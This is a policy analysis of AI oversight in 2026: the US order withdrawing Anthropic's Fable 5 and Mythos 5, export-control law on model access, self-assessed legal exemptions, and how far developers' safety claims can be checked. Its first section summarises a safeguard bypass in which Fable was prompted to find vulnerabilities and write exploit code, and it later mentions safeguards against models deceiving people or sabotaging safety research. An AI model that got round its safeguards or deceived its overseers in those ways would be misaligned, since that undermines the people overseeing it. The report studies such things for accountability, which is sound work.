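Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was the safeguarded version for general use, while Mythos went only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence, as with the later 5.2 versions. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected.

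On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June to take both models down within 90 minutes, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. The formal order arrived at about 5:30 p.m.

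The order was an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without issuing a public rule. This one required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

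| Date | Government action | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | The general public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign persons | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Exemptions for Mythos 5 only | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Order withdrawn | The general public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations |

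The letter of 26 June exempted a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on both models, but it continued to restrict Mythos to US organisations that the government had approved, and said it was working with the government to extend access to others. A foreign customer who could not get Mythos in July might have struggled to tell whether the reason was a legal control, an informal agreement or Anthropic's own policy.

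### Who could judge the evidence

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable using a method that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. It reported that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had led Fable to do only routine defensive work and had exposed none of its special abilities.

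Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and took a similar view. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending software need a model to answer. Her opinion carries some weight because she had seen the evidence, but Anthropic had given her the report, and readers cannot know whether other experts would have agreed.

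The administration's case also came largely from unnamed sources. One told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Amazon's involvement is a reason to take the concern seriously, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from a false alarm.

The two sides seem to have been judging different risks. Anthropic considered what the bypass had produced, which weaker models could match. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set, which suggests the government was thinking about the abilities that Fable's safeguards restricted. Comparison with weaker models was the right test if the method worked only for routine tasks, but it would be much less reassuring if someone could have adapted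 the method to harder ones. Only people with the report and access to the model could investigate whether such adaptation was possible.

Developers and governments also had no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's method would score low on the first two.

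The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, was best placed to settle the matter. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public learned of this verdict from Anthropic, which did not say how many attacks CAISI had tried or how many had worked. The statement is probably accurate, though incomplete, because Anthropic had a strong reason not to misquote an agency whose department could restrict its models again. But anyone who relies on it is still relying on a company's account of an independent test of its own model.

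BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler said that this was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler's and Anthropic's accounts can both be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. But neither gave the public enough information to see how the tests led to the order.

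Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this one known technique. The company acknowledged that the filter would also block harmless coding requests more often than before.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Most customers never receive a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, often through an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the model. Until June 2026, BIS had not treated this remote access as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position to a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power over the cloud was outside the export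 rules. Other opinions applied similar reasoning to software on US servers, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The AI Diffusion Rule kept to this distinction. A company in Brazil would have needed BIS's permission to receive the weights of a model above the threshold, but not to query the model through an API. BIS wanted customers around the world to keep using the most advanced models without holding copies. By contrast, the June order required a licence for foreign users of Fable who would never hold the weights, regardless of how much computing Anthropic had used to train the model.

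Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order may have been the first time Commerce treated an AI model itself, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. Commerce relied partly on its power to stop exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the model's reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for using the power against every foreign person in every country.

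Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS regulate remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the bill. The agency would have had less need for a new law if it already had this authority.

No other department had to approve the order. BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on export licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process. Skipping that consultation risks errors like those the GAO found in 2002, but spending weeks on it would have defeated the order's purpose if the danger was real. Even so, a few hours of discussion with one company gave the government little chance to find mistakes in its own assessment.

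Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that had built its platform around Fable, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion argued in its complaint that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind most dual-use controls, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. No court appears to have ruled on the company's arguments, so it is still unclear whether Commerce can lawfully treat access to a model as an export.

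BIS has since issued a public rule on remote access, but it concerns chips. The November 2026 restriction on supplying data centres that have Chinese customers applies once those customers receive a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 570 of AMD's MI325X chips. Wiley concluded that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. WilmerHale doubted that BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule, since Congress has not passed the remote access bill.

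The rule can still affect companies that sell access to models. In BIS's view, a data centre may be providing computing power "for" a Chinese company even if its direct customer is based elsewhere. Holland & Knight explains that this applies when the customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A chip seller may therefore need to find out who buys the tenant's AI services as well as who rents the data centre.

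### What "not controlled" means for a US model

If a developer tells a customer in December 2026 that its closed model "is not controlled", the customer can check part of this claim without the developer's help, because the public control list no longer includes entry 4E091. The number of training tokens no longer determines whether the weights fall under that entry, so the claim is easier to verify than it would have been if BIS had enforced the 2025 rule.

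Even if a developer correctly states that its model is unlisted, the model, like EAR99 goods, may still need a licence because of its destination, buyer or use. Those conditions depend on the customer, so the developer alone cannot vouch for them.

The customer cannot look up whether the developer has received an is-informed letter. The June order never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules, and the public heard about it because two popular models stopped working. Nvidia disclosed an earlier letter, which restricted its H20 chip in April 2025, in a filing to investors that also reported a $5.5 billion charge. A letter that affected only a few customers of a private company might never become public. The November rule gives BIS a further power to inform companies individually, by such letters, that they need a licence for specified items.

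Governments can also limit access without a formal control. The guide on Mondaq notes that OpenAI reportedly agreed in June 2026 to let the US government approve or reject certain customers. A developer under such an arrangement could truthfully call its model uncontrolled while turning away customers the government had not approved.

Independent verification would not have protected Anthropic's customers in June. An auditor with full access to Fable and Anthropic's records on 11 June would have found no letter and no entry that required a licence for using the model through an API. That finding was out of date by the following evening, although nobody had changed the model. The auditor might have found the same weakness in the safeguards that Amazon found, but predicting the order would also have required predicting how officials would respond to that weakness.

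A more useful statement would be narrower and dated. The developer could say whether the statement covers the weights, API access or both, confirm that it has received no letter or informal instruction limiting who may use the model, and promise to tell the customer promptly if that changes. Outsiders would still find the statement hard to check, but if it were in a contract and proved false, the developer could face a claim for damages, much like the warranties in Grossman's model. Such a claim would not keep the service running, so a customer like Legion, whose product depended on one model, also needs a second model it can switch to at short notice.

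Kessler's testimony suggests such orders could happen again. When asked why the next developer would cooperate with a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution. Developers that take part may face fewer surprises, since officials can raise objections before customers depend on a model. But Anthropic had told the government about Fable beforehand and still lost it within days.

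### Chinese models and the chips behind them

Many buyers have turned to Chinese models with published weights, which they can run on their own computers. According to Mondaq's guide, these and other Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different companies' models. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy that a buyer has already downloaded.

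The claim that such a model "is not controlled" is fairly safe if it refers only to the weights. The 2025 rule exempted published weights even while 4E091 was on the list, and BIS described this as its general practice. The claim is much harder to assess if the buyer also wants to know whether anyone broke US export law in making the model. The buyer cannot tell from the weights whether the developer trained the model on chips that it bought legally, smuggled Nvidia chips, rented chips in another country or Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend.

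Rented chips show most clearly how a developer's honest statement can later become doubtful. For several years Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips rented time on them in South-East Asia, and many suppliers believed this was legal. In November 2026 BIS declared that its 2023 rules had always required a licence to export chips for a data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the centre's computing power. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. A Chinese developer could have stated in good faith in 2024 that it had trained its model on legally rented chips, and US officials might now disagree.

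BIS's position covers those who supplied or held the hardware, so a company using the finished model has not necessarily broken the law. The guidance is broader for Chinese-made chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate US rules, because their makers had probably designed or produced them in breach of export controls. The warning relied on General Prohibition 10, which Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes as a ban on selling, storing, using or otherwise dealing with an item known to be connected to an export violation.

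A buyer who downloads a model and runs it on legally purchased Nvidia chips is not using an Ascend chip, even if the developer trained the model on thousands of them. The 2025 rule connected some weights to the chips that produced them, but only for closed models above the threshold, and BIS has removed that provision. A buyer who sends requests to a service that runs on Ascend chips is in a weaker position, because those chips process every request. It is uncertain how far the prohibition extends to remote customers, so US companies and companies with a lot of US business have the most reason to take legal advice before using such a service.

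According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told companies to protect themselves by confirming with the supplier that it had all the necessary authorisations. This leaves the buyer relying on another self-assessment, from a supplier that could only say no by admitting to a possible violation. Documents such as chip purchase records or a cloud company's invoices would be better evidence, but they could only show where a training run was supposed to have taken place. The buyer would still have to trust that the developer had not used other chips.

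Buyers may not be able to rely on a model's country of origin either. K2 Think, from the United Arab Emirates, is based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Singapore's SEA-LION has also moved to a Qwen base. A buyer who chose either model to avoid questions about Chinese training chips would still need to ask how Alibaba trained Qwen. The local developer may have no way of knowing, even if it is completely open about its own work.

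## Firms that decide for themselves whether a law covers them

Nobody knows how many goods American exporters have labelled EAR99, so nobody can calculate what share of those labels are wrong. The same problem arises under any law that leaves firms to judge whether it covers them. Researchers have studied it most closely in New York City, where a law on hiring software took effect in July 2023. The newest AI laws in Europe, California and New York State also depend on companies recognising that they are covered.

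### How an employer can fall outside Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate "impact ratios". If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination that may deserve investigation. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

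The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has defined "substantially assist" narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores therefore needs an audit, while another using the same software may not need one if it gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's rating.

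A job applicant cannot see how an employer weighs the score. An employer that decides it is exempt does not have to tell anyone, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the employer's discretion "unfettered".

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the documents that the law requires. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about any documents the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates in total. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

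Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for these missing documents, and only some of them would involve breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have concluded that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or prefer to keep its audit private. It may have notified candidates by email, or posted the documents where the students did not find them. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation because they don't know whether the employer had to produce it.

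The compliance rate is very uncertain because the study doesn't show how many of the 267 employers the law covered. Assuming it covered all 14 employers with audits and New York jobs, about half of the covered employers complied if the law covered 10% of the 267, but only about one in ten did if it covered half.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Many audits are therefore probably missing because employers decided, rightly or wrongly, that they were exempt, although employers who felt sure of their position may have been more willing to reply. One company said it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had given up the tools, so a missing audit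 can mean that an employer took the law seriously.

The audits that employers did publish were favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people working in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level, and several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but they explain why a lawyer might recommend withholding them. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more.

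In Grossman's model, sellers disclose because buyers treat silence as bad news. A job seeker in New York has no reason to treat an employer's silence that way, because an employer hiding a bad audit looks the same as one that sorts applications by hand.

### A longer search

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while more than 98% used software to track job applicants, according to an industry report. This comparison also doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because the law covers tracking software only if it scores or sorts candidates and the employer gives the result enough weight.

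The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city apparently keeps no public collection of audits. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues saved permanent copies of the audits they found.

They also showed that an audit can look reassuring because information is missing. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. In an invented example, 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.84 of the men's. If another 50 women did not state their sex and 15 of them advanced, the true rate for women would be 57 out of 150, or 38%, and the true ratio would be 0.76, but an employer could still publish 0.84 in good faith.

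### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. These concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the independence of the auditors and how employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

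The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for more than one of them, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. DLA Piper reports that city staff had not used the agency's own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

The agency had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had published audits, so they had accepted that the law applied to them, or at least acted as if it did. The Comptroller's comparison therefore shows how badly the agency checked public documents, but not how many of the employers without audits were wrong to consider themselves exempt.

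To find those employers, the agency relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency, and one operator advised the caller to complain to the employer. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because applicants rarely know that software has scored them. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power and seldom used it.

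The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak evidence of compliance, because the agency was missing most complaints and had overlooked most of the possible violations in the material it reviewed. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

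That may change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a larger budget and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. Legislators elsewhere have left employers less room for judgement. Illinois has drafted rules that would require notice whenever AI is used to "influence or facilitate" an employment decision, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Under that wording, employers would have to give notice whether or not the software's score outweighed the recruiter's.

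### Making firms declare an exemption

American food law has for decades let manufacturers decide for themselves whether a new additive needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An additive is exempt if experts generally recognise it as safe, and the manufacturer can make that judgement without telling the agency. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 of these decisions that companies had voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer had judged safety in 22% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm it had chosen in 13%, and a panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultant in 64%. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels. The study did not test whether these conflicts of interest led to unsafe decisions, and it could not examine an estimated 1,000 substances that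 manufacturers had cleared without notifying the FDA. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths, the agency asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had assessed that use of caffeine, and none had. A follow-up study, *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023), found that seven people held 46% of panel seats between 2015 and 2020. In August 2026 the FDA proposed making notification compulsory, though companies could start selling before it had finished its review, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026). Arnall Golden Gregory, in *Self-GRAS No More*, expects a legal challenge because the FDA acknowledged in 2016 that it had no express authority to demand these notices.

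The European Union recently had to decide whether AI companies should declare when they exempt their own systems from its rules on high-risk AI. The AI Act lists uses it treats as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and places strict duties on providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. Under Article 6, a provider can exempt a listed system if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. The system must do one of a few limited jobs, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already completed, or preparing material for a human decision. Systems that profile people never qualify. For example, a program that converts CVs into a standard format might be exempt, but one that predicts how well each applicant would perform would not.

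In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that providers would no longer have had to enter exempted systems in a public EU database, only to keep a written self-assessment. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would weaken accountability. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council of member states agreed on a text that still requires registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The final law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July.

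A provider that exempts a system must therefore write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system, and give the written assessment to national authorities if they ask. The authorities can reject the assessment and impose the full high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the main high-risk duties, so there is no record yet of how many providers exempt their systems or how often they are right to. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

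Registration should give regulators and researchers a list of exempted systems to sample from, which New York City lacks. The list will have gaps, because a provider registers an exemption only if it accepts that its product is an AI system with a listed use. A provider that mistakenly believes its product has some other use will not register it.

### Notifying Brussels about a large model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold that BIS chose for model weights. Under the formula in the AI Diffusion Rule, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

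The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used, but the Commission decides. The provider therefore has less discretion than an employer in New York, although it still calculates its own computing use. The duty also applies to companies based outside the EU, because the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

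If a provider does not report a model, the Commission can classify it on its own initiative, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can also demand documents, test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. These are strong powers, but someone must first suspect that the model is over the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but no such list, or count of notifications, appears to be public so far. With such a list, outsiders could see which well-known models with estimated training compute above 10²⁵ floating-point operations were missing and ask why.

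### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework.

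Suppose a start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earned $400 million last year. It must report incidents but needs no safety framework, even if its model is as dangerous as any on the market. If it had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, neither set of duties would apply. The company's accounts could confirm its revenue, and investors or tax authorities will often have seen them. But the evidence of how much compute it used is in its own training records, as was the case under the repealed American export control.

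New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures but also requires large developers to register with the state, which had opened registration by November 2026. California keeps no such register, so a developer that wrongly considers itself exempt there publishes nothing. This risk is small for the best-known companies, which have published frameworks and whose revenue and models are clearly above both thresholds. It is greater for a company that is growing quickly or that builds a large model only for its own use.

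| Law | What the firm judges for itself | What it must tell the authorities about its status | Who can demand evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Whether software weighs enough in its hiring decisions | Nothing | The city's consumer and worker agency |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Whether a listed system does only a limited job | An entry in the EU database | National authorities |
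| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Whether training took more than 10²⁵ operations | A notification within two weeks | The European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue exceeded $500 million | Nothing | The attorney general |
| New York State, RAISE Act | The same as in California | Registration | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general |

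California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The law gives no state body a routine right to inspect a model or its training records, so an investigation would probably start with a whistleblower, an incident or an outside complaint. The first prominent complaint came six weeks after the law took effect.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was treating it as High as a precaution.

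That choice meant restricting the model. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. A company that wanted the lightest rules could have cited its doubts about the evidence as a reason to stay below the threshold.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged a few days later that OpenAI had still broken SB 53, citing a different set of safeguards. OpenAI's framework called for protections against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered these protections and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and, as Fortune noted, prohibits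 misleading statements about compliance.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed the model lacked. It admitted to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

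The timing weakens OpenAI's defence somewhat. A safety framework is useful to outsiders because the developer commits to it before knowing how burdensome a particular model will be to protect. If the developer explains an ambiguous commitment only when it releases a model, readers cannot tell whether it always meant that or chose the interpretation to suit the release. On the other hand, OpenAI published its reading before anyone had complained, which a company trying to hide a breach would probably not have done.

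An outside auditor could have established which safeguards were running on 5 February and examined the evidence about the model's autonomy. If the model had long-range autonomy, OpenAI would have been in breach even on its own reading. If not, the case would depend on what the framework meant, as the Keysight case depended on what export law covered. A court might also have to consider SB 53's exception for statements about compliance that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Vague wording could help a developer qualify for that exception, because it makes more than one reading reasonable.

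California's attorney general does not appear to have published a finding on the allegation. Without one, customers have OpenAI's statement that it complied, an outside group's statement that it did not, and a framework that OpenAI wrote and interpreted itself.

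## Audits of what developers publish

OpenAI and the Midas Project could argue about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's system card. Other researchers have examined many such documents to see how much an outsider could check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric for reproducibility, using only the information released with each claim. Only 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable.

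The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test was not fully described, or outsiders had no access to the test conditions. OpenAI's claims about Astra have all three problems. They use the vague phrase "sufficiently minimize," leave out the jailbreak prompts, and involve a special access tier.

Chaudhury assessed whether a reader could check each claim, not whether it was accurate, so the other 48 claims could all be true. The sample is also so small that, even if Chaudhury had drawn it at random, the share of verifiable claims in all such documents could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%.

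*From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study by Mahule, reached a similar conclusion. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. It found 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated, and the rest in between. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies used different scales, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

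### A reporting standard for weapons tests

To judge whether a description of a test is complete, a reader needs to know what it should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions, on chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They fall into six groups:

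- **Relevance:** which threat the test concerns, which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and an example question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, how the developer wrote the grading criteria, and who or what marked the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get the best performance out of it.
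- **Performance:** average or best scores, the number of runs and the margin of error.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same test, or another comparison if a human one is not feasible.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

STREAM rates how a test is reported rather than the test itself, so a developer could get full marks for a careful account of a poor test, or even of invented results. When details would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

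Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-documented test, while the Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's report varied by test, meeting 11 of 20 criteria for one on laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

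Reed and colleagues judged each of the 23 criteria by the best example in any of the three reports. They found 16 at least partly met, including eight fully met. No report met the other seven, even partly. None of the developers published an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely which results would have overturned its conclusions.

The omissions can change how a reader understands a score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison is loose.)

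OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later published a harder recommended version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and on that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but readers could not tell how much the choice mattered.

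In the Opus 4 report, Anthropic described a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" without giving an example. A reader could not tell whether the model had to recall facts from a textbook or plan and solve problems, abilities that pose very different levels of danger.

All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and scoring the reports took some judgement. To limit errors, two of them scored most tests independently, and they invited the companies to dispute the results. The reviewers chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report was probably worse. Their impression is that reporting has improved over the years. In one recent example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer states that it ran every automated benchmark three times and asked the knowledge questions in a single turn, without tools or worked examples. A reader can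 tell from these details that someone with better tools might get more out of the model than the scores suggest.

### What it would take to check one claim

A typical safety claim is that a model "does not provide meaningful uplift to novices". Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed with the model than without it. A reader would need at least six pieces of information to check the claim.

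| Information | Question for the developer | How the answer can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What did the novices have to do? | Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out in a laboratory |
| Comparison group | Who were the participants, and what did those without the model use instead? | Uplift looks smaller if the comparison group has another capable model |
| Elicitation effort | How much time, training and software did participants have, and did the model refuse requests? | A half-hearted attempt makes a capable model look harmless |
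| Threshold fixed in advance | How much improvement counts as "meaningful", and when did the developer decide? | A developer that decides afterwards can set the bar just above the result |
| Model version | Did participants use the model that customers will get? | An earlier version, or one with different safeguards, may behave differently |
| Uncertainty | How many people took part, and how wide is the margin of error? | A small trial can miss a large effect |

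A hypothetical trial shows why uncertainty and the threshold have to be read together. A developer decides in advance that a rise of 20 percentage points in the success rate would be meaningful. It gives 30 novices access to the model and another 30 only an internet connection. Nine people (30%) succeed with the model and six (20%) succeed without it. The rise is 10 points, half the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 32, so the trial does not rule out an effect well above the threshold.

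With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be 3 to 17 points. The larger trial would show that the model helps novices, though by less than the developer considers meaningful. The developer could write "no meaningful uplift" in good faith after either trial, but only the larger one would justify it.

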